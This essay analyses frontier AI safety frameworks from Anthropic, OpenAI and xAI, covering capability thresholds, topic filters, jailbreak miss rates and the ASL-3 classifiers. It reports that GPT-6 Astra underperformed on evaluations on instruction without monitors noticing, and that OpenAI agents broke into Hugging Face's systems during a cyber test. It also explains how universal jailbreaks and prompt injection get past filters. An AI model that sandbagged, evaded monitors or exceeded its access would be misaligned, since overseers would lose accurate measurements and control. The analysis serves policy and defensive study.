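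Precaution lets a developer decide what to do without resolving whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act. Instead, it found that its models spent a long time in what it calls a "zone of ambiguity", because quick biology tests could no longer show whether they had crossed the threshold. The wet-lab trial it supported took so long that more powerful models were available by the end. Being unable to rule out that a model had crossed the threshold was enough to justify Anthropic's own safeguards, but the company admits that it was a weak argument for imposing them on anyone else.

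### ChatGPT agent, Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI made a similar choice in July 2025, two months after Opus 4. It treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could carry out tasks with a browser and other software, as High in biology and chemistry. It did so as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company had set out plans for stronger safeguards and more outside testing in June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold for biology. Under OpenAI's framework, such work should start once a model seems likely to cross a threshold, before any formal decision.

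In June 2026, Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Claude Mythos 5 was below CB-2. In 2025, that uncertainty might have been enough to trigger stronger safeguards, because Anthropic had to establish that a model was sufficiently far below a threshold. The 2026 policy has no such rule. It requires Anthropic to discuss in its regular reports whether it believes it has crossed a threshold, and if Anthropic is unsure, it can truthfully say that it does not believe so. Anthropic had also reworded CB-2 a few weeks before making this judgment.

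GPT-6 Astra is the clearest case of a developer announcing that a model had crossed its highest threshold. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It also paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. By September 1, OpenAI had found that Astra had reached the Critical level, and it explained this finding in *Path to Astra* (2026).

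Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because known flaws may appear in a model's training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra succeeded much more often than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led tests, it built an attack that, when a well-defended browser opened a file, escaped the browser's protections and ran commands on the computer. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

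The threshold refers to unknown flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems". OpenAI's published evidence covers a browser and an operating system, which falls short of "many", though the company may have had more evidence that it did not publish. It said it based its conclusion on the investigation as a whole. If the evidence was incomplete, OpenAI chose the more cautious conclusion.

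In its 2025 framework, OpenAI said it would halt further development at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards, and that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from April 2025, criticized the company for not having worked out its response to Critical capabilities. OpenAI was still working on that response when Astra arrived. In an August 18 post, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it wrote that it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported the same day that a rewrite was under way.

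OpenAI did slow down, partly because of a separate incident in July, when OpenAI agents taking a cyber test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It stopped reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and held back its largest planned run until August 28. Smaller-scale work continued under stricter controls. On September 1 OpenAI said that safeguards for a Critical model must cover malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model itself, and declared Astra's sufficient. It released the model two days later, with its most advanced cyber abilities open only to a limited group, and announced no new version of the framework with either decision. OpenAI therefore settled the standard for Critical while preparing to release the first model that had to meet it. The precautions may have been good,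 but nobody outside OpenAI could compare them with a standard written beforehand.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when testers told Astra to underperform on evaluations, it could do so without the company's monitors noticing. This weakens any future conclusion that a model of this kind falls below a threshold, but it casts no doubt on the Critical designation, because a model cannot find unknown flaws by underperforming. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI should respond to the risk of underperformance with testing methods that overcome it, or assume a cautious upper bound on the model's ability.

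OpenAI has since added more steps. Its post *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) describes one safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before release. OpenAI also said it had introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a given use, and was holding back its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, until the model met its standards.

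### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's policy has the longest public record of changes. The first version, from September 2023, relied on fixed tests. It required Anthropic to test its models every three months, or sooner if they grew fast enough, and to leave a sixfold buffer in scale between the models it tested and a threshold.

A year later, Anthropic reported that it had broken some of these rules in small ways. One round of tests was three days late, some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's ability, and the tests in one area did not establish the sixfold buffer. It judged that none of this had posed more than minimal risk. Version 2.0, released in October 2024, relaxed the rules. It lengthened the interval to six months, dropped the sixfold buffer, and replaced the fixed tests with an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold.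 There were sensible reasons for this, since the delay had improved the late tests and nobody could predict the right size for a buffer. But a company that breaks a rule, judges the breach harmless and then loosens the rule will have trouble convincing outsiders that it will keep the next one.

The early changes added some requirements and removed others. Version 2.0 stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards, and added a threshold for models that speed up AI research. Version 2.1, in March 2025, added a threshold for help to state weapons programmes and dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models that needed the level below. Version 2.2 took effect on May 14, 2025, the same month as the Opus 4 decision. It no longer required ASL-3 security to stop sophisticated insiders or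 insiders working under pressure from a state. Anthropic argued that its main worry was many users getting unguarded access, and that a universal jailbreak was more likely to cause this than theft by an employee.

#### The pledge to pause

Anthropic had promised not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, released in February 2026, dropped that promise. Anthropic presented the change as an answer to a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer stopped to build safeguards while others carried on without them, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the field. It added that this situation had not yet arisen.

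The current version commits Anthropic to delay in two situations. The first is when it has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The second is when there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make a strong case for their safety and Anthropic's own precautions fall short of theirs. A model counts as highly capable only if it crosses the threshold for automated AI research, so crossing CB-2 alone would trigger neither commitment, though Anthropic still promises its existing protections against biological and chemical weapons whatever others do. Since April the policy has also stated that the company may pause in other circumstances and would strongly consider doing so. METR found conditions for halting development in eight of the twelve policies it compared in December 2025, but it counted Anthropic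 on the basis of version 2.2.

One objection to the collective action argument is that every developer can make it, and if they all do, nobody stops. OpenAI's framework allows a narrower exception. If a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own, but it must first confirm the facts rigorously and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

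Events in 2026 suggest that a single company can pause briefly. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, OpenAI said it had suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models even though this put it at a competitive disadvantage and it did not know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. Anthropic delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks. Anthropic's argument concerns pauses long enough for a company to lose its position, and neither company has shown that it would accept one.

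#### The rewording of CB-2

Version 3.3, which took effect on May 26, 2026, changed the definition of the threshold for novel weapons. The table compares three versions of that definition.

| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Actor** | State programmes with moderate resources and expert teams | Threat actors such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing | A well-resourced team |
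| **Amount of help** | Substantial uplift, for example through new designs or much faster work | Significant help | Replacement of scarce expertise, so that the team need not recruit a world-leading specialist |
| **Scale of harm** | None given in the definition | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

The new wording makes the threshold easier to cross by counting a weapon no worse than COVID-19, but harder to cross by requiring the model to replace a specialist. A model that halved the time an expert team needed for a project, without making any member unnecessary, would plausibly have provided significant help under the February wording, but it would not cross the present threshold.

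Anthropic says that it revised the threshold "to better track the threat model of concern". It had described its April edits as mostly clarifications, but in its changelog it wrote that this one "revises" the threshold. There is a good case for the new wording, since replacing a specialist is more definite than giving significant help. But the timing is awkward, because the definition changed in late May and in June Anthropic made its least certain judgment so far under the new one. A developer could remove much of the suspicion that such timing creates by reporting its verdict under both wordings for the first model it assesses after a change.

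### Developers as judges of their own thresholds

Critics of OpenAI's April 2025 revision of its Preparedness Framework argue that a threshold gives little protection if the company it binds can rewrite it. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi objected that the company was downgrading and excluding key areas of risk, and that its list of changes was incomplete. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that a framework "isn't much of a commitment" if it does not say how sure the company must be. OpenAI promises safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm but gives no figure for what is sufficient, so it could become more permissive without changing the text.

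Some changes to thresholds and tests will be improvements, so banning all changes would not be sensible. Anthropic, for example, concluded that its original threshold for models that could copy themselves required strong safeguards at a level of ability that did not need them. Fixed tests can also miss new dangers. Outsiders can better judge a change if they know whether the company made it before or after seeing the relevant model's results, who approved it, and whether anyone independent could examine the reasoning.

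Anthropic relies mainly on the Risk Report, which it must publish every three to six months. Each report has to cover the models' abilities, the safeguards and their effectiveness, the remaining risk, and why the company believes the benefits justify that risk. If the argument for going ahead depends heavily on the claim that rivals' models are as dangerous, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. The board approves changes to the policy in consultation with the Trust, and Anthropic publishes each new version with a list of changes. About once a year, an outside party checks whether the company followed its own procedures.

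External review goes further, because the reviewers see the full report and publish their disagreements. They must have no financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to anyone there, and since April 2026 the Trust has had to approve them. But a full review is required only when a report covers a model over the threshold for automated AI research and its redactions would prevent an outsider from judging its conclusions. Crossing CB-1 or CB-2 does not require one, although the Trust can ask for a review at any time and Anthropic can volunteer for one. Outsiders do sometimes examine Anthropic's biology work, as MCNAIR did when it reviewed the testing of Mythos 5.1.

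The timing also limits what reviewers can do. They receive the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it, and have 30 days to comment. Their criticism can embarrass the company but cannot stop a release. Anthropic says it is working towards having reviews finished before the board considers a report. Fewer employees now receive complete reports. Since July, Anthropic has had to give the unredacted version to at least 200 employees, whereas previously all staff with regular clearance received it.

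OpenAI's procedures give outsiders a smaller role. Its framework does not require an outside judgment on whether a model has crossed a threshold. Under the framework, OpenAI will work with third parties to test models and safeguards when it thinks a release warrants it and suitable testers are available, and its Safety Advisory Group may seek independent opinions. OpenAI also promises to publish its reasoning for major releases.

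### What the law requires

Governments have begun to turn these voluntary documents into legal duties, mostly without setting the thresholds themselves. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. The framework must explain how the developer defines and assesses the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. The developer still chooses those thresholds, but because it must "comply with" its published framework, it breaks the law if it ignores it.

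The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is more specific about the form thresholds should take. For each serious risk, companies that have signed the code must define measurable tiers in terms of model capabilities, though they may add other measures such as estimates of risk. At least one tier must be one that the model has not yet reached, which keeps a developer from running out of thresholds. This requirement could soon matter to OpenAI, because Astra has reached Critical, the top level of the company's own scale, in cyber. If OpenAI's European tiers follow the same scale, it will need to add another tier.

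New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Anthropic describes it, SB 53, and the European code as part of a move to make frontier developers publish frameworks for catastrophic risk. Illinois also has a frontier AI measure, SB 315.

Companies sometimes use documents other than their best-known policies to comply with the law. Anthropic handles the legal requirements in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. Its Responsible Scaling Policy uses "catastrophic risk" in the ordinary sense and leaves the statutory definitions to that framework. OpenAI published a counterpart, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026. It serves as OpenAI's official framework under California law and as the public summary that the European code calls for. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation for managing the most serious risks and included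 practices that go beyond the law. Finding out whether a company may legally abandon a particular threshold therefore requires knowing which document contains it, because a promise that appears only in the voluntary policy may be much easier to withdraw.

At the start of December 2026, InfoCom reported that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, had proposed shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. A developer would have to prove that it had adequate safeguards each time one of its models was about to pass an agreed level. A few hours before the proposal, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had proposed legislation on the pace of frontier development. OpenAI's proposal would answer part of the objection about moving thresholds, since no single company could change a shared one, but it leaves open who would enforce the limits and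 what role governments would play.

OpenAI favours using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, alongside other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and do not reflect gains from methods such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published values for its own models, but it calculated them with internal code, and outsiders cannot check them.

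## Filtering by narrow topic

In August 2025 xAI adopted topic filters for biological and chemical weapons that applied however capable its models were. It published its list of topics and, for one model, its filter's error rates, so outsiders can check some of what it claims. (The company has since changed its name, and SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) use the new one, but it published its frameworks and model cards under the older names.)

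### How xAI chose its topics

xAI based the list on the steps an attacker would have to take. Its August 2025 framework describes a cycle in which someone plans an attack, finds a design for a pathogen, builds it, tests it and uses the results to improve the design. xAI worked with SecureBio, RAND, the US standards agency NIST and the Engineering Biology Research Consortium to identify five steps where withholding help would slow the attacker down: planning, circumvention of supply controls, materials, theory and methods.

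AI-powered filters monitor conversations for content that falls under any of the five steps and reply with a brief refusal. xAI aims them at detailed information and substantial assistance, so a general question about the same subject may still get through. The materials category is more clearly defined than the theory category, because it refers to published government lists of controlled pathogens and chemicals, while theory covers how certain traits of pathogens work, which many virologists study.

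The filters differ from xAI's basic refusal policy, under which its models decline requests that show clear intent to commit a crime that could severely harm others. An attacker can get around that policy by hiding the purpose of a question. A topic filter applies regardless of purpose, so it can stop that attacker, but it also stops an honest researcher who asks the same thing. xAI allowed exceptions for vetted users and for information that anyone can easily find, for example with an internet search. The second exception is hard for a filter to apply, because identifying a question's subject is not enough to determine how easy the answer is to find.

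Outside evidence supported protecting biology and chemistry. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), published the same day as the framework, at first included a paragraph on tests by the UK AI Security Institute. The tests found that Grok 4 without safeguards, like other frontier models, posed a plausible risk of helping a non-expert make a chemical or biological weapon. The AI Lab Watch blog post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* reproduces the paragraph and reports that xAI removed it within two days without announcing the change.

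#### Why nuclear and cyber requests had no filter

For nuclear and radiological weapons, xAI relied on obstacles outside the model. It cited strict controls on nuclear material and government programmes that keep sensitive nuclear information secret. Because of that secrecy, xAI was reasonably confident that its models had not trained on such information. AI Lab Watch accepted that Grok 4 probably lacked dangerous nuclear abilities but objected that the same reasoning would also clear every future model.

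The reasons were different for cyberattacks, where outside testers had found xAI's models weaker than human professionals and the company was still looking for critical steps at which it could enforce restrictions, as it did in biology. Until it found some, it relied on its basic refusal policy. Such steps may be harder to find in hacking, because a security engineer searches for the same flaws as an attacker and neither needs a controlled substance.

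Even a topic list depends partly on capability testing. xAI left cyberattacks off its list because its models tested as too weak, and it had to keep testing to know when that changed. By June 2026, xAI was treating AI-assisted cyberattacks as a core risk and included moderation filters among its defences against them.

### The 1-in-20 criterion

xAI also set a number that a system had to meet before release. With SecureBio, xAI wrote a set of restricted and harmless questions about biology and chemistry, and required that the system answer fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted ones. It set no limit on how many harmless questions the system could refuse, so a filter that blocked all of biology and chemistry would have passed.

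AI Lab Watch objected that xAI had not specified whether the limit applied only to ordinary questions or also to jailbreaks. It also objected that xAI measured the answer rate on a fixed set of questions, whereas real attackers change their wording until something works, and that xAI did not mention red-teaming the filters. The blog reported that after xAI published the framework, Grok 4 still complied with a direct request for nerve agent instructions. About a week later the model refused, and a quick test suggested that the system was now blocking certain words.

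xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (November 2025) reported on a new filter that the company described as more robust. xAI had trained it on a mix of real and synthetic requests and used Grok to generate attacks. On direct requests for restricted knowledge, the filter's false negative rate was 0.03 for biology and 0.00 for chemistry. The rates rose to 0.20 and 0.12 when the requests included a prompt injection, text written to make an AI system disregard its instructions. The table converts xAI's later refusal figures into false negative rates so that readers can compare them with these.

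| Model | What xAI measured | Biology missed | Chemistry missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 (November 2025) | Filter alone, direct requests | 3% | 0% |
| Grok 4.1 (November 2025) | Filter alone, prompt injection | 20% | 12% |
| Grok 4.20 (April 2026) | Filter alone, direct requests | No figure | No figure |
| Grok 4.5 (July 2026) | Refusals with all safeguards on | 2.1% | 3.3% |
| Grok 4.6 (August 2026) | Refusals on the same test sets as Grok 4.5 | 0% | 0% |

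The 1-in-20 limit applies to answers from the whole system, and the model can decline a request that the filter lets through. The Grok 4.1 filter alone would meet the limit for direct requests but miss it by a wide margin under attack. On a broader set of harmful requests, the model answered 5% to 7%, depending on whether it reasoned first. If it also answered 7% of the biology requests that got past the filter under attack, the whole system would answer about 1.4% of all biology requests made under attack (7% of the 20% that got past the filter), well inside the limit. This calculation assumes that the model is no more likely to answer the requests that got past the filter than those in the broader set. xAI did not publish a combined rate that would test this assumption.

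The Grok 4.1 figures have other gaps. xAI tested single questions, not conversations in which a user approaches a subject gradually. It did not say how many questions it used, which matters most for the perfect score in chemistry. If there were 100 chemistry questions, a filter that misses 3% of such requests would still have about a 5% chance of catching them all. xAI also reported no false positive rate in the card. It did disclose that a mistake had limited the refusal tests in earlier cards to English prompts, leaving out the other five languages in the test.

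Five months later, xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) again stated that the filter refused "almost all direct requests" for restricted knowledge. It no longer gave miss rates for direct requests or attacks, so nobody outside xAI can tell whether the company reduced the 20% miss rate for biology.

xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) returned to publishing numbers but measured something else. With all safeguards on, the system refused 97.9% of dangerous biology queries, 96.7% of chemistry queries, and 97.9% of radiological and nuclear ones. The miss rates for biology and chemistry would satisfy the old criterion, although the questions come from different sets. These figures don't reveal how much the topic filters contributed. The card describes dedicated filters only for biological and chemical weapons, yet the refusal rate for nuclear queries was as high as the rate for biology, which suggests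 that refusal training alone can stop most requests of this kind.

Grok 4.5 complied with 0.73% of forbidden requests under jailbreak attack, while the system missed 2.1% of the biology queries. Attacks are unlikely to make a system safer, so the jailbreak test probably contains requests that are easier to recognise. Results for the next model also varied with the test. xAI reports that Grok 4.6 complied with 0.04% of the company's standard jailbreaks, but its compliance on StrongREJECT, a public jailbreak benchmark, was 3.9%, up from 1.5% for Grok 4.5.

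### A threshold without a number

Grok 4.5 scored 65.5% on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), about three times the average score of expert virologists. xAI nevertheless calls the model's dual-use knowledge "solid but sub-threshold" and concludes that it would give limited practical help to someone already trained. xAI does not state the threshold in the model card. In the next card, xAI reports a score of 67.4% for Grok 4.6 and again places the model below the threshold. It refers to the June 2026 framework, which it says "defines the capability thresholds".

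In its current framework, xAI promises to review "risk tiers" for each kind of risk, add a safety margin, and weigh all the evidence when judging whether a model has reached a threshold, but it gives no score for any tier. xAI has also dropped the 1-in-20 criterion, which it had kept in its December 2025 version along with the critical steps. The framework therefore has no numerical criterion for releasing a model, either for what the model can do or for how often its safeguards may fail.

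xAI has published threshold values for these capability tests only in a February 2025 draft. It marked the values as examples and planned to replace them within three months. The table compares them with xAI's latest published score for a Grok model on each test.

| Test | Example threshold | Reference score in the draft | Latest Grok score |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 15% | 22.1%, expert virologists | 67.4%, Grok 4.6 |
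| WMDP, biology | 65% | 82.2%, GPT-4 | 90.0%, Grok 4.6 |
| ProtocolQA, multiple choice | 50% | 79%, human experts | 79%, Grok 4.20 |
| BioLP-bench | 20% | 38.4%, experts | 37%, Grok 4.1 |
| Cybench | 30% | 35%, leading model in 2024 | 53%, Grok 4.20 |
| WMDP, cyber | 50% | 55.3%, GPT-4 | 90.1%, Grok 4.6 |

Grok models have exceeded all six example values, but xAI may have meant those values for models tested with safeguards on. Existing models had already exceeded several of them when xAI wrote the draft, which would be strange for thresholds meant to warn of new abilities. The draft also states that safeguards are adequate "only if Grok's performance on the relevant benchmarks is within stated thresholds", which suggests that a capable model could meet the thresholds by refusing to answer. AI Lab Watch found the draft ambiguous about whether safeguards would be on during testing. It also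 thought that testing with them on would be confused, because a low score would not show how well the safeguards would withstand an attack.

A later score might bear on that second reading. According to the Grok 4.5 card, the model got 90.9% on the WMDP biology questions with its safeguards on, far above the draft's 65%. But the Grok 4.6 card lists the same score among results that, unless otherwise stated, xAI obtained without safeguards, so one of the two descriptions is probably wrong.

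It is also unclear what would happen if a model crossed xAI's threshold. Grok 4.1 scored 61% on the VCT and Grok 4.20 scored 54%, and xAI wrote that it had added input filters to both because of their biology and chemistry results. It then treated a higher score, 65.5%, as below the threshold. These statements are consistent if the threshold marks a more serious danger than the one that called for filters, but then xAI would need to explain what further protection that danger requires, and it has not. xAI may use exact thresholds internally, but outsiders cannot check whether a model falls below them without seeing the numbers.

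### Ten answers and three flags

The protection a given miss rate provides depends on what happens after the filter catches someone. Suppose a novice needs ten separate answers to make a weapon, and each request has a 5% chance of getting past the filter, slightly more than xAI's 2025 criterion allowed. Each answer would take 20 tries on average, so all ten would take about 200. If a blocked request has no further consequences, a patient person could make that many tries in a few days.

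Now suppose the provider closes an account the third time the filter flags it. The novice has to get all ten answers with no more than two failures along the way. With a miss rate *p*, the chance of this is

*p*¹⁰ × [1 + 10(1 − *p*) + 55(1 − *p*)²],

where the three terms cover zero, one and two failures before the tenth answer. For *p* = 0.05 the result is about 6 in a trillion. A novice who opened a new account after each closure would lose about 63 accounts on average. The table repeats the calculation for the Grok 4.1 filter's other miss rates.

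| Miss rate | Average tries for ten answers | Chance of ten answers on one account | Average accounts lost on the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% (biology, direct) | 333 | 4 in 100 trillion | 107 |
| 5% (xAI's 2025 limit) | 200 | 6 in a trillion | 63 |
| 12% (chemistry, under attack) | 83 | 3 in 100 million | 24 |
| 20% (biology, under attack) | 50 | 5 in a million | 13 |

On these assumptions, a mediocre filter that closes accounts is far better than an excellent one that lets people keep trying. Even at a 20% miss rate, the novice would almost certainly fail on a single account. The provider would then have to make new accounts hard to get, for example by requiring a verified identity for each one, since the novice could easily create 13 email addresses.

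But the figures in the table assume that each attempt has an independent chance of getting past the filter. In practice, a filter usually gives the same result for the same text, so a blocked question stays blocked until the attacker rewords it. Some questions may be blocked in any wording, and no number of attempts would get an attacker the answer to one of those.

A universal jailbreak helps the attacker because the filter's misses are no longer independent. Suppose that 1 attacker in 20 has a method that always works and the other 19 always fail. If they all send the same number of requests, the filter still misses 5% of requests. But the attacker with the method gets ten answers in ten tries and is never flagged, so the rule about flags never applies. The chance that a given attacker succeeds on one account is now 5%, about 8.5 billion times higher than with independent misses, although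 the filter's measured error rate is the same.

On the 1-in-20 criterion, AI Lab Watch pointed out that resisting most attacks does not matter much if a user can easily find one that works and keep using it. For the same reason, a low average over many jailbreaks can hide a serious failure. If a test contained 1,000 equally common methods, of which 999 never worked and one always did, the compliance rate would be 0.1%, which looks excellent. A developer would learn more by reporting the success rate of the best single method and how long testers took to find it.

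Closing accounts still helps against attackers who have to search for a jailbreak themselves, because each failed attempt brings them closer to losing access, but it does nothing against someone who learned a working method from others or developed it on another account. The provider then has to find the method in its logs and retrain the filter. In 2025 AI Lab Watch could find no plan at xAI for detecting and responding to misuse in this way, unlike at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In its August framework, xAI had said only that it might revoke accounts involved in an imminent and significantly harmful event. A year later, xAI wrote that it monitors use "at the session and user level" to detect and stop attack patterns, but it gave no rule for closing accounts.

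A strict rule would also affect legitimate users. If a filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless questions, a biologist who asks 500 of them has about an 88% chance of being flagged at least three times. A provider cannot choose a sensible flag threshold without knowing the false positive rate, and xAI has not published that rate for its filters.

### Why a short list is attractive

A developer can put a topic filter in place far faster than it can run a laboratory trial of what a model can do. Nolan (2025) reported in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* that Grok 4 came out that July without the safety documentation that is standard in the industry, and AI Lab Watch found that it had no meaningful guardrails at release. By August 20, xAI had chosen its five steps and described filters for them. The first filters evidently worked poorly, but xAI could improve them without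 retraining the model, and it introduced a new filter with Grok 4.1. It could also combine filters with other measures that take little effort, such as the fixed instruction described in xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), which is sent with every API request and reminds the model of the company's safety policy.

A published list also makes a developer's claims easier to check, because an outside expert can write questions on each topic and count how many get answers. AI Lab Watch argued that a company wanting to show its safeguards are robust should share red-teaming results or at least make specific, falsifiable claims about what the safeguards will block. xAI's five steps came close to such a claim, but the company dropped them from its framework in June 2026 and lost much of this advantage. The new text refers only to filters for queries on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear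 risk, which is too vague for anyone to tell whether a given answer is a failure.

The main advantage of a topic filter is that the developer does not have to determine what the model can do, which Anthropic could not determine for Claude Opus 4. The filter stays on even if testers underestimate the model or the model underperforms on purpose.

Narrow topic filters leave most of biology open. xAI's list covers laboratory methods specific to pathogens that infect animals and does not mention ordinary cell culture, so it would not block the student with the dying cell cultures. A broader filter on anything to do with growing viruses might well stop her.

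### What a short list misses

A filter that lets the student through will also let through someone growing a dangerous virus who asks for the same help without mentioning the virus. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, cell culture was the task on which models came closest to helping novices significantly. A filter that covers only the steps an attacker needs doesn't block help with general laboratory skills, where a novice may gain most. Blocking that help too would block a large part of everyday biology, so the developer has to accept this gap or find another way to identify dangerous users.

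A topic filter can also miss whole categories of harm that are not on its list. *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* (Gliha and Freeman, November 2026) describes tests by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for the US Congress. Its investigators got past the safeguards of four major AI platforms and obtained plans for attacking an electrical grid and building an explosive. A filter for xAI's five biological and chemical steps would not have been expected to stop either plan. Refusal training is supposed to cover such cases, but it evidently failed on these platforms.

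Topic filters are also sensitive to wording. A classifier learns to recognize texts that resemble its training examples, but two requests for the same information can be worded differently. In the Grok 4.1 results, prompt injection raised the biology miss rate nearly sevenfold, even though it changes only the text around a request and not the knowledge requested. The simplest filters look for particular words, so they block a vaccine researcher who names a pathogen and pass an attacker who describes it without naming it.

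xAI now makes much the same criticism. In September 2026 it wrote that a system that reacts only to words such as "pathogen" or "toxin" will block routine research and miss disguised hazards, whereas one that inspects the data can tell them apart. It therefore combines filters with monitoring and with refusal training meant to teach the model to infer what a task is for. xAI also warned that refusing useful biology can delay the detection of an outbreak, and it describes the safeguards on Grok 4.5 as "high-precision and non-intrusive".

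The change in the framework's wording fits this position. In 2025, xAI applied heightened safeguards to requests that posed "a foreseeable and non-trivial risk" of mass violence or help with weapons of mass destruction. In June 2026, it tied them to requests that "demonstrate intent", or from which the user's intent is identifiable. The new test should block fewer legitimate researchers, but it gives up the topic filter's main strength, its ability to stop people who hid their purpose. How much that matters depends on how well the model detects hidden intent, and LatchBio found Grok 4.6 better at this than the other models it tested. A request's topic still matters a good deal. In one internal test, Grok 4.6 refused 90.7% of the most sensitive questions, even though xAI describes them as non-malicious.

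AI Lab Watch criticized the filters as part of a longer attack on the framework, but it was more worried about stolen models and loss of control. It thought misuse through a provider's own servers was a relatively small problem, partly because an attacker can turn to open-weight models or to products with weak safeguards. On that view, xAI's filters need only make Grok no more helpful than those alternatives. This is a much easier standard to meet, but it becomes stricter if other developers improve their safeguards or if Grok moves ahead of the open-weight models in biology.

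Finally, a list of topics contains no rule for when to strengthen the filters. A 5% miss rate may be tolerable when the missed answers are little better than a textbook and unacceptable when they could replace an expert, yet the filter and its release criterion would be the same in both cases. The June 2026 framework lists events that may lead xAI to test a model again, such as a major update or a serious incident, but it does not commit the company to better filters if the results are worse. xAI could keep its topic list and also promise, for example, that any model above a stated VCT score will have filters in every product that offers it, and that outside testers will first spend a set number of hours trying to find a universal jailbreak.

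## Building classifiers that hold against determined users

A filter can meet a limit such as xAI's 1 in 20 and still fail against one patient person. A capability threshold instead describes the person the developer worries about, so the safeguards have to stop someone who can reword a question, learn from each refusal and come back the next day. The ASL-3 standard, under which Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, therefore called for safeguards "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model and did not set a block rate.

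Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) sets two tasks, which are to identify the likeliest ways a model could help someone obtain and use a weapon and to put significant obstacles in the way. After consulting biosecurity specialists, the company concluded that a novice would need answers to dozens of questions over weeks or months. A jailbreak could supply that help only if it worked on most questions in the field and left the answers detailed and correct. Many jailbreaks fail the second condition because prompts that the filter can't interpret are often hard for the model to interpret too. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that two jailbreaks cut Claude Opus 4's score on graduate-level science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%. The gap worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find a jailbreak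 that lowers the score even less.

Under this target, a developer needs to know how many hours a skilled tester takes to find a universal jailbreak, how much detail survives in the answers, and how quickly the method can be blocked once someone finds it. Block rates on test questions still help check coverage, but a higher rate isn't always better. Before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic found that its classifiers blocked 64.6% of WMDP questions and 72.3% of VCT questions, counting a block on either the question or the answer. Both tests leave out the most dangerous material, so a filter that blocked every question in them would be too broad. The same classifiers blocked 99.7% of 10,000 disguised versions of 25 biology questions that Anthropic considered harmful.

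The new target's weakness is that nobody can say exactly when a developer has met it. Anthropic set no minimum number of hours, arguing that there are no solid real-world statistics for calculating the risk. It compared its safeguards with the situation at the time it wrote the standard, when almost anyone could find and use a universal jailbreak. A determined group could still jailbreak a system that was far better than that.

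### What ASL-3 leaves out

ASL-3 does not protect single, widely available facts because its threat model concerns people whose projects are likely to fail at one of many practical steps. A fact that anyone can look up would help them little, whereas months of troubleshooting might help them a great deal. For the same reason, the standard does not aim to stop jailbreaks that work on only a few questions. It also excludes harms unrelated to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for which Anthropic relies on its other safeguards. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the classifiers initially covered only biological weapons, while the company considered adding others.

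Protection is weaker against someone who needs only a little help. A novice might get a complete plan from the model in one session and then carry it out alone. Anthropic thinks this is less likely than a long series of questions but says it cannot be confident. If Anthropic is wrong, the effort needed to find a universal jailbreak matters less, because one good answer could be enough.

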